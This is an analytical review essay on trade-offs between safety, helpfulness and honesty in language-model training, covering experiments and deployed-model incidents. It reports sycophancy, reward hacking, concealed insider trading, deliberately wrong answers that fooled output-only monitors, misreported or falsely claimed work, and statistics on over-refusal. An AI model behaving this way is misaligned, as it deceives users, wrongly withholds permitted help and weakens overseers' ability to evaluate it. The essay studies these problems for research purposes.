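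Garriga-Alonso cites a simulated company where an AI trader used inside information and concealed it. The rate of this behavior fell to nearly 0% when system prompts strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He concludes that the model had been guessing what its managers wanted. This shows that the model followed instructions, including instructions to do wrong, but not that it had good values. He also cites an experiment where lying fell from 25% to 5% when researchers used a lie detector as part of the reward in RL. He argues that reward hacking leads to other misconduct only when the model perceives the hacking as wrong, which fits the success of inoculation prompting.

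Transformer's article accepts that alignment has progressed but argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. The experiments support part of that reply. Developers have increased RL and alignment work at the same time, so comparing successive models can't show that more optimization caused the improvement. In the OpenAI study, models improved when the reward targeted good traits, but not when it targeted general helpfulness in the same conversations. OLMo 3 also became more sycophantic during RL, and RL on maths problems led to the loss of "I don't know" answers. Both results count against the idea that more optimization improves models by default.

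If there is a basin, it must also be shallow enough for 6,000 examples of insecure code to move GPT-4o out of it. A model in a basin should return to it after a small disturbance. Later harmless training provides some evidence of this, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment can persist on prompts like those in the harmful data. The OpenAI result on harmful medical training supports Garriga-Alonso more directly. It would support him further if ordinary RL caused the resistance, which the experiment's design does not rule out.

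Asking models about themselves can't settle the dispute. A model may answer that it would oppose becoming more deceptive because training has rewarded that kind of answer, and Han and colleagues found that questionnaires predict models' behaviour poorly. Researchers could run a better test by training a model away from several good traits, then continuing with data that rewards none of them. They could then measure whether the traits recover together, on prompts both similar to and different from the harmful ones.

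## Training for helpfulness, safety and capability at once

When OpenAI rewarded fifteen good traits, the model's scores improved on most other evaluations, but it also refused more requests. Developers often face mixed results like this because they want one training run to make a model safer and more helpful without making it less capable. A trade-off between two traits may come from the traits themselves or only from the training method. If some model or response does well on both, the traits are compatible at that level, and the training failed to produce the combination.

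How helpfulness and harmlessness are defined can also create or remove a conflict between them. Askell and colleagues point out that the two reduce to a single criterion if being harmed is never in a person's interest and withholding a benefit always counts as harm. They kept the two separate because they found it easier in practice to distinguish causing harm from withholding a benefit. Under the single criterion, refusing a harmless request is a harm. But refusals typically earn full marks on safety tests and none on helpfulness tests, so a model that refuses everything will show a trade-off regardless of why it refuses.

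### The early results

Anthropic's papers from 2021 and 2022 reported that the alignment tax depended on model size. Small models lost some general ability, while larger ones lost little or improved. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites two other early findings. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness got worse at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Lin and colleagues later found that alignment training could reduce core abilities such as reading comprehension.

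Two remedies also date from this period. While training InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in updates on pretraining text, so the model kept practising what it had learned before. Sun and colleagues note that this kind of replay reduces the losses but needs more computation and careful tuning. Lin and colleagues averaged the parameters of the model from before and after alignment training:

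$$\theta = a\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

With $a = 1$ the result is the fully aligned model, and smaller values give up some alignment to recover some ability.

More recent results only partly support the finding about size. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same kind of safety data and tested how well they followed precise instructions. With DPO, scores fell by 6.5 points in the smallest model, 2.2 in the middle one and 1.1 in the largest. With SFT, they fell by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, so the largest model lost the most. These models are small by current standards, but the difference between SFT and DPO suggests that size alone doesn't determine the tax.

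Helpfulness and harmlessness also still conflict in reward models. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data and on both. The mixed model often did much worse than the model trained for a single goal. However, the harmlessness-trained models did better than the helpful one on tests with answers that seem helpful but are imprecise or misleading, so learning to judge harmlessness improved one part of judging helpfulness.

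Safety training can also reduce a model's reasoning ability. Huang, Hu and colleagues named this loss the "safety tax" in 2025, in a paper about models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In one experiment from January 2026, safety training lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K's school maths problems from 87.4% to 20.8%. Training for reasoning doesn't automatically make models safer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, conclude that leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other models on safety, robustness and privacy.

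### How to measure a Pareto frontier

Researchers compare remedies by plotting each trained model's safety against its general ability. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model in the comparison scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples with SFT and then DPO, and repeated the training with several methods for limiting the alignment tax. The table shows their average results on four safety tests and six tests of general ability.

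| Version | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| With averaged parameters | 77.6 | 54.5 |
| With LoRA (a small set of added parameters) | 89.2 | 42.9 |
| With gradient projection | 87.8 | 55.0 |

Without the last row, the frontier contains the original, averaged, ordinary and LoRA models. Mixing in general data is off the frontier because averaging did better on both scores. Data mixing and averaging, the two older remedies, recovered some ability mainly by reducing safety.

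Gradient projection beats both of them on both scores, so it moves the frontier outward. Ordinary safety training scored 0.6 points higher on safety but 3.2 points lower on general ability. Gradient projection reaches a safety score near 88 while losing less than two points of general ability, though a reader who saw only the first five rows might have expected a loss of about five. A measured frontier includes only the best results so far, so it can show that two traits are compatible but not that they conflict.

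### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

Gradient projection tries to improve safety without disturbing what the model can already do. The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases, and an ordinary update moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues change the update as follows:

1. They choose small sets of examples that represent abilities worth keeping. In the main experiments, one set covers helpfulness and the other truthfulness.
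2. They calculate the gradient for each set and convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, called $u_1$ and $u_2$.
3. They calculate the safety gradient $g$ and subtract the part that lies along those directions.
4. They update the model with what remains, and recalculate the protected directions every few steps.

The third step is

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j (g \cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

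Suppose a model has two parameters, with a safety gradient of (−3, 4) and a truthfulness gradient of (2, 0). An ordinary update on the safety loss with a small step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $(3\eta, -4\eta)$. The safety loss falls by about $25\eta$, but the truthfulness loss rises by about $6\eta$. Projection reduces the safety gradient to (0, 4), so the safety loss falls by about $16\eta$ and the truthfulness loss stays about the same.

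Projection avoids an alignment tax but also gives up any alignment bonus. If the safety gradient had been (3, 4), an ordinary update would have improved both safety and truthfulness. Projection would still have removed the shared part, because it subtracts everything along the protected direction, whether or not it does harm.

Projection most clearly helped with following instructions. Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen's instruction-following score from 64.3 to 51.9, but with projection it fell only to 64.0. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 without projection and to 57.7 with it. Some other scores were worse with projection. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU was 70.6% with projection and 72.1% without it, and Llama's score on one of the four safety tests was 45.8 with projection and 59.4 without it.

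Sun and colleagues summarize the Qwen result as a rise in average gain from 33.98% to 42.74%. This figure is less informative than it looks because it averages each test's percentage change from the original model, so a test with very low scores can dominate it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the original model scored 3.3%, the ordinary version 0.5% and the projected version 3.0%. SimpleQA alone accounts for about 7.5 points of the 8.8-point rise.

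Further DPO experiments tested which parts of the method mattered. With only helpfulness examples as a reference, SimpleQA accuracy stayed low, at 1.9%. With only truthfulness examples, it recovered to 3.2%, but the model followed instructions less well than with both. When the team never recalculated the protected directions, SimpleQA accuracy was no better than without projection, so the directions that need protecting evidently change during training. In SFT, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and just over 4 hours for mixing in general data.

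These results suggest that the training method caused most of Qwen's losses during safety training. But the method that uses reference examples protects only the traits those examples represent. If a developer leaves out examples of calibration or warmth, the method won't prevent a safety update from changing that trait.

### Conflicts in particular attention heads

Another approach is to change where the updates go. A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, gave each head $h$ a conflict score before any safety training:

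$$C(h) = \frac{1-\cos(g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{gen}})}{2}\; e^{\,r_{\text{gen}} - r_{\text{safe}}}$$

The first factor is 0 when the gradients for safety and general ability point the same way in that head, and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The second factor comes from switching off each head in turn and ranking the heads from 0 to 1 by how much this changes general accuracy ($r_{\text{gen}}$) and refusals ($r_{\text{safe}}$). A head with a gradient cosine of −0.5, $r_{\text{gen}} = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{safe}} = 0.2$ scores about 1.5, while a head with a cosine of 0.5 and the ranks swapped scores about 0.12.

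The team then used SFT on 10,000 harmful and harmless requests to train either all the heads, the quarter with the highest scores, the quarter with the lowest, or a random quarter. They measured the loss of general ability per point of safety gained. The table applies this measure to their average results.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
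| Highest-conflict quarter | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| Random quarter | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

In all three models, safety training reduced general ability least when the team trained only the low-conflict quarter of heads. In Llama, this raised average safety from 67.2 to 92.6, slightly more than training every head did. It lowered general ability from 66.1 to 61.3, while training every head lowered it to 36.8. In Qwen and Mistral, training only the low-conflict heads improved safety less than training every head did.

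Cai and colleagues conclude that a small group of high-conflict heads causes most of the loss. This fits Qwen, which lost 22 points when only those heads were trained and 27 under full training. It fits Llama less well, since Llama lost 10 points when only the high-conflict quarter of its heads was trained and 29 under full training. Much of Llama's loss must come from training many heads at once.

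Part of the loss may also come from models no longer writing out their steps. After full training, Qwen's accuracy on MMLU was almost unchanged, at 67.8%, but its accuracy on GSM8K had fallen from 91% to 24%. In an example from the paper, a fully trained model gives a wrong total for the number of frogs in two lakes without showing any steps. Such a model may still be able to solve the problem, in which case the right data might get it to write out its steps again with little extra training.

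The team also tried PCGrad, an older method that edits a gradient only when it conflicts with another. When applied to all of Qwen's heads, it cut the loss of general ability to under 3 points, though safety rose less than with ordinary training. In Mistral, it raised general ability by 3 points and safety by 9.

Gradient projection and head selection are compatible explanations of the same loss, since the first identifies harmful directions of change and the second identifies sensitive parts of the model. Cai and colleagues trained only one kind of parameter within each head, the query projections, so their map leaves out most of the model, including the layers thought to store much of its factual knowledge.

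### Safety first, then helpfulness

Developers can also train for one goal after another. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) cites some methods that train for harmlessness before helpfulness and others that train for both together. When the goals are trained in sequence, the second stage may undo the first.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this on agents, which are models that take actions with tools. The benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks with simulated tools, and most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Before safety training, a Qwen model guessed a dose and entered it in the medical record. After the training, it asked for the new dose. A judge model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for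 safety and separately for helpfulness.

Plaut used DPO to train four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other, or for both at once. The persistence ratio measures how much of the safety training survives a second stage of helpfulness training:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{s_{\text{safe, then helpful}} - s_{\text{helpful}}}{s_{\text{safe}} - s_{\text{helpful}}}$$

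Each $s$ is the safety score after the training named in its subscript. If a model scores 2.5 after safety training, 1.5 after helpfulness training and 2.3 after both in sequence, the ratio is 0.8/1.0, or 80%. A ratio of 1 means the second stage removed none of the safety gain from the first, and 0 means it removed all of it.

When helpfulness training followed safety training, 84% of the safety gain persisted on average. In the opposite order, almost none of the helpfulness gain persisted, with averages of 11% and 4% at two training strengths. Safety training therefore dominated the result in either order. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, and helpfulness rose only slightly when that training came second. A second stage that changed nothing would preserve 100% of the first stage's gain, so high retention is reassuring only if the second stage achieved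 its own goal.

Across all the training set-ups, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness ($R^2 = 0.77$, a correlation of about −0.88). Training on both at once followed the same trend. But in the attempts used as training data, safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$). An agent can earn full marks on both by using its tools to find out what is safe before acting. GPT-5 mini averaged 2.4 for safety and 2.5 for helpfulness, better on both than the original Llama model (1.4 and 2.3).

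The tasks therefore don't force a trade-off, although the training produced one. One possible reason is that asking the user a question is easier to learn than investigating first. Asking gets full marks for safety but usually only 2 for helpfulness. The data for training on both goals also contained far fewer usable pairs, and the small models may not have been capable enough to investigate first. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

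### Compassion first, then helpfulness

In another order-of-training experiment, helpfulness training had a much larger effect. Seawell and colleagues started with a Llama 3.1 8B model mid-trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They then ran SFT on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness data (Dolly) or coding data (Magicoder). They tested the models with ANIMA, which measures whether a model considers animals' interests when they are relevant. In one example, a farmer asks for help managing wild horses and mentions culling them. The model trained on helpfulness data described culling and fencing, with a budget. The model trained on coding data also discussed culling, but it raised the ethical difficulties and included alternatives such as fertility control.

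| Training after the compassion documents | ANIMA score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on helpfulness data | 35.7% |
| SFT on coding data | 65.2% |
| RL on helpfulness data | 15.4% |
| RL on coding data | 30.3% |

Coding SFT made no statistically significant difference. Both RL runs lowered the score a lot, so coding data doesn't protect compassion under every method. The two RL runs used different reward models, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

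Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data overlaps with moral reasoning inside the model, while coding data mostly doesn't. This resembles the idea behind gradient projection, but they didn't measure the overlap. A simpler explanation is that the Dolly data made the model worse in general. The dataset has known quality problems, and the model's score on ANIMA's control questions was 56% before SFT, 22% after helpfulness SFT and 78% after coding SFT. A second helpfulness dataset had a similar effect in RL, but the experiment has no neutral third dataset, so it can't show whether helpfulness data does more damage than usual or coding data does less.

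The results for broader moral reasoning are less reliable. On 67 English questions, the coding model beat the helpful one by 25.5 points in one evaluation and by only 2.8 in another. The compassion result is more consistent, because the coding model also outscored the helpful one on questions in other languages (48.6% to 22.9%).

Several differences could explain why safety persisted in Plaut's agents but compassion did not persist in the other model. Plaut's first stage used DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe actions, which directly rewarded the tested behaviour. The compassion came from a small set of documents, which gave the model less practice applying it to users' requests. In the second stage, Plaut's DPO penalized movement away from the safety-trained model, whereas the helpfulness SFT trained the model to imitate new answers that rarely mentioned animals.

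The two studies also measured different things. Plaut compared the final model with one that had only helpfulness training. Calculating the same ratio for compassion would require a Llama model with the Dolly training but without the compassion documents. About half of the compassion would have persisted if that model scored 10%, and none if it scored 35.7%. The earlier experiment on documents about aligned AI included this kind of comparison, and about two-thirds of the gap survived post-training. Neither order is therefore safe in general, and the drop from 60.2% to 35.7% doesn't mean that the documents stopped having an effect.

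### Honesty against harmlessness

A refusal can be safe but dishonest, as when a model says it can't answer a dangerous question even though it knows the answer. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dishonesty in Helpful and Harmless Alignment* that rewarding harmless responses teaches models to lie in this way. They found an internal honesty direction in three chat models and measured weaker honesty along it during refusals than during helpful answers. When they strengthened this direction, all three models gave more harmful answers.

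This is weaker evidence of a conflict than it seems. The team tested two versions of the intervention. One lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA in two of the three models, so it may have disrupted the models' behaviour rather than made them more honest. The other made all three models more accurate on TruthfulQA and more likely to give harmful answers. Even then, the conflict depends on how a model refuses, because a model that says it won't help, instead of claiming that it can't, can be both honest and harmless.

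Newer models sometimes resolve the conflict in a worse way, by deceiving the user. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound compliant but are deliberately wrong. More capable models do this more convincingly. The answers fooled every monitor in the study that looked only at the output, so a safety test may record a harmful answer when the model has withheld the information. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could still detect the deception. The measured correlation between honesty and harmlessness therefore depends on whether the test checks that the harmful answers are true.

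Honesty about what a model doesn't know conflicts less clearly with helpfulness. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) describes training models to decline questions they can't answer. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 rated the original model's helpfulness at 8.62 and the honesty-trained model's at 8.61. But the helpfulness test consisted of tasks such as summarizing and creative writing, where a model seldom needs to admit ignorance. A test with difficult factual questions could have shown a larger drop.

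Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, compared methods of training for all three traits. The table shows the percentages for two of these methods, the earlier H³Fusion and their own AlignX with the LLaMA-2-7B model. The honesty score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that always says "no comment" scores zero.

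| Method | Trained for | Helpfulness win rate | Unsafe answers | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H³Fusion | helpfulness | 67 | 46 | 27 |
| H³Fusion | harmlessness | 60 | 33 | 32 |
| H³Fusion | honesty | 7 | 3 | 41 |
| AlignX | helpfulness | 86 | 32 | 42 |
| AlignX | harmlessness | 80 | 23 | 77 |
| AlignX | honesty | 81 | 6 | 61 |

With H³Fusion, honesty training nearly eliminated both unsafe answers and helpfulness, as would happen if the model declined almost everything. With AlignX, the honesty-trained model was about as safe but still won 81% of helpfulness comparisons. The severe trade-off with H³Fusion therefore came from the method rather than from honesty itself. The two methods differ in several ways, so it's unclear from this comparison which change helped.

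In the AlignX rows, harmlessness training raised the honesty score more than honesty training did, and honesty training reduced unsafe answers more than harmlessness training did. Either the spillover between these traits was very large, or the tests measure something that both kinds of training improve, such as a more careful style of answering.

### Training only to comply

Some developers train helpful-only models, which are meant to comply with every request. Researchers need them to measure dangerous capabilities that an ordinary model would refuse to demonstrate. These models also show what happens to other traits when training removes refusal, which is one part of harmlessness.

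Helpful-only training has varied side effects, many of them undesirable. Some helpful-only models give misaligned answers to ordinary questions, much like the models trained on insecure code. Many agree with users who express delusions, and they often show less sympathy toward users in distress. Some still refuse certain requests, or express regret about a harmful answer when a user asks about it afterwards. In control runs, the same amount of training on harmless data didn't cause serious misalignment, so the compliance data must have caused much of the change.

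These changes don't always follow from compliance. In the insecure-code study, a model that had learned to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned in the same way. The source and style of the training answers seem to matter. Researchers have also trained models on a written description of a coherent helpful-only character and examples of compliance. This greatly reduced the misalignment and expressions of regret, and the models still complied. Sycophancy was harder to separate from compliance, and the models still often agreed with delusions despite attempts to prevent this in training. Sympathy for users also remained low by default, but partly returned when researchers asked for compassion in the system prompt.

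## What happened in deployed assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

### What OpenAI changed and what it tested

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with SFT and then with RL that combines several reward signals. Some of these signals concern whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and others whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's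 responses.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The tests before release gave little warning. Scores on maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. But this test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had rewarded the same kind of approval, so the A/B test wasn't an independent check.

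Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. The data from users was positive, and OpenAI chose to release the update despite the testers' concerns.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

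OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. In September, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) described a similar case, citing *The New York Times*. The 2025 policy covers deception, but other safety rules may have led to the cancellation.

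### Which correlation failed

OpenAI had a good reason to use the ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Approval therefore correlated with quality among the earlier model's responses, but it also correlated with sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses.

A simple model shows how this can become a problem without any change in what users like. Let $P$ be the primary reward, $U$ the users' ratings, $s$ a response's sycophancy and $w$ the weight on the ratings. The covariance between the combined reward $R$ and sycophancy is

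$$\operatorname{Cov}(R,s) = (1-w)\operatorname{Cov}(P,s) + w\operatorname{Cov}(U,s)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward has a covariance of −0.10 with sycophancy and the ratings have a covariance of +0.15. If the ratings get 20% of the weight, the combined covariance is −0.05, and training tends to reduce sycophancy. At 60% it is +0.05, and training tends to increase sycophancy. The sign changes at 40%. A reward can therefore be useful at a low weight and harmful at a higher one.

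In this model, responses with higher ratings can still be better on average after the weight changes. The correlation failed between versions of the assistant. Users seemed to like the new version, which OpenAI took as evidence that it was better, but it was worse by the company's own standards.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user encouraged to make an impulsive decision may rate the answer highly before learning how the decision turns out. The company planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which might make approval a better measure of quality but would make the feedback slower to collect.

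The accounts don't establish how much of the change came from the ratings. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. ChatGPT's memory of a user also made sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode resembles an overoptimization curve, but OpenAI published neither the reward weights nor results from intermediate checkpoints. A smaller weight on ratings might have improved the model or caused a milder version of the same problem.

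### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effect of rewarding approval in a more controlled setting. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred. In the simpler method, the model learned by SFT to imitate the message the majority chose and the reasoning that had produced it. In the second method, it also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of both messages.

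El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task. They measured how often the simulated audience preferred a trained model's message to the original model's. They also used GPT-4o to detect misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other messages. Where the table shows two results, the first is from the simpler method.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Untruthful messages before training | Untruthful messages after training |
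|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% / 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% / 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% / 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% / 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% / 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% / 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |

The models became more persuasive in nearly every case and less truthful in five of the six. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80 when the article's figure was at least 78. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in social media posts.

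The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often while its rate of disinformation fell by up to 29%. Llama had started with by far the highest rate on that task, so some of its false claims may have been unpopular.

The abstract makes the trade-off look more regular than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. The election figures pair a gain from Llama with harms from Qwen. The largest figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is correctly paired with a 7.5-point gain. It corresponds to a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts.

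El and Zou also report a strong positive correlation between performance and misalignment in eight of ten cases. But each case includes only three models, the original and two trained versions. If both trained versions outperform the original and are less truthful, a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that more pressure would produce proportionally more harm.

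Qwen's win rate in the sales task barely changed, yet its misrepresentation rose by 57% with the simpler method. Some of the increase may therefore have come from fine-tuning in general rather than from learning what persuades people. Training the same models on randomly chosen messages would separate these two causes.

The gain in persuasion carried over to people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama's product description to the original model's 56.2% of the time. They had the same role as the simulated customers, so the result confirms that the model learned to appeal to buyers but doesn't measure whether participants noticed false claims.

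Unlike OpenAI's mix of signals, this reward penalized falsehood only through the audience's judgement. Buyers who can see only the pitch are unlikely to recognize an invented detail, and so are many people who rate a chatbot's answers.

### Safety and refusals in successive Claude models

Developers publish system cards, which report how a new model performed in pre-release tests. The cards usually compare the model with earlier ones, so they offer some evidence on which traits improve together as training changes.

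Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is useful because it gives results for several models on the same version of each test. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested each model in seven languages, measuring how often it avoided helping with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones on sensitive subjects. The first figure in each table cell is for the model without a system prompt, and the second is for the model on the Claude website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

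| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.9% / 99.5% | 0.01% / 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% / 99.2% | 0.59% / 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% / 98.5% | 0.09% / 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.7% / 99.5% | 0% / 0.34% |

Without a system prompt, the newest model, Fable 5.1, refused the fewest harmless requests but also gave the most harmful answers. Much of the difference from Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give a dose for an injection but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use, so part of the difference reflects a disagreement about whether this kind of advice is harmful.

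The system prompt made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. This familiar trade-off was fairly small. In Fable 5.1, harmful answers fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. Harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones in actual use, so even a small increase could affect many people.

Across the four models, by contrast, safer models didn't consistently refuse more. The correlation between the two columns on the website is almost zero, though four models are far too few to make it reliable. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on both, which shows that a developer can improve both traits at once. Earlier comparisons of more than a hundred models, which used harder harmless requests, had found a strong conflict between the two traits.

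### Honesty and sycophancy

The two refusal tests cover only part of what changed between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also used AI investigators to run about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model's behaviour. The next table combines results from this audit and other tests.

| Trait | Change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | less |
| Misreporting the contents of files or messages | much less |
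| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | less |
| Refusing harmless requests | slightly less (0.03% to 0%) |
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | fewer (97.1% to 94.7%) |
| Honesty under pressure on MASK | lower |
| Answers to difficult factual questions | more right and more wrong |
| Warmth | lower |

Different kinds of honesty changed in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1 misled users less about its own work and about what they had given it, but it was more willing to contradict its beliefs when a system prompt asked it to. For example, it would write that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning showed that it recognized the claim as false but considered the request low-harm. Testing only one of these kinds of honesty would have misled a developer about the other.

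Sycophancy and warmth fell together, as we would expect from the experiments on warmth. Mythos 5.1 was also more likely to discourage users or moralize. But Anthropic may have changed the training for each trait separately.

Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Sonnet 5, was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and hallucinated less. On cybersecurity tasks in the company's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. Sycophancy and some kinds of hallucination fell in both comparisons, but compliance with harmful requests fell in this one and rose in the other. In both, the model that complied with fewer harmful requests also refused more harmless ones.

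### When a model answers more questions

Hallucination rates can rise because a model knows less or because it answers more often when it is unsure. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini reported results on PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people. The o3 model answered more questions correctly than the older o1 (59% versus 47%) but also hallucinated more often (33% versus 16%). OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and false.

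If the remaining questions went unanswered, o1 left 37% of all questions unanswered and o3 left 8%. Compared with o1, o3 answered 12 percentage points more of the questions correctly and 17 points more incorrectly. Accuracy on answered questions therefore fell from about 75% to 64%. By these measures, o3 was more capable than o1 but less reliable, similar to what happened when RL on maths problems taught models to stop answering "I don't know".

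Hallucination rates didn't keep rising in every later model. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a hallucination rate 65% lower than o3's on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. This was a different test from PersonQA, so the two results can't be combined into one trend.

Mythos 5.1 had a milder version of the same change. Anthropic found that it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models must answer without looking anything up. The benchmark subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero. The difference between the two models' scores was within the margin of error. By the same rule, o3 would have scored 26 on PersonQA and o1 would have scored 31.

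The rule penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. This may be reasonable for trivia, but a user asking about a drug interaction would probably prefer a model that abstains more. Whether a newer model is better therefore depends on how harmful a mistake would be, even when its scores for right and wrong answers are known.

### Why system cards are hard to compare

Developers update their tests between releases, so the same model can score differently in different cards. Anthropic notes that this is why its scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards. For the 5.1 models, it replaced its test on influence operations with a broader one. The safest comparisons use scores from a single card, which limits them to a few recent models.

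OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has a section called "Coding Deception". OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), calls the corresponding section "Blocker Deception", as does OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Scores under the two names are comparable only if the test stayed the same.

Developers also fix the faults they measure. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks only after the GPT-4o update, so later improvements in sycophancy may reflect that attention rather than a natural link with other traits. If OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception, the released models also exclude a case in which capability and honesty may not have improved together.

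Anthropic writes in the cards that it aimed in post-training to match the 5.1 models' behaviour to the values in its constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, but it doesn't list the rewards or their weights. We therefore can't tell whether a single change both reduced over-refusal and made the model more willing to write false claims on request, or whether these effects came from two separate changes.

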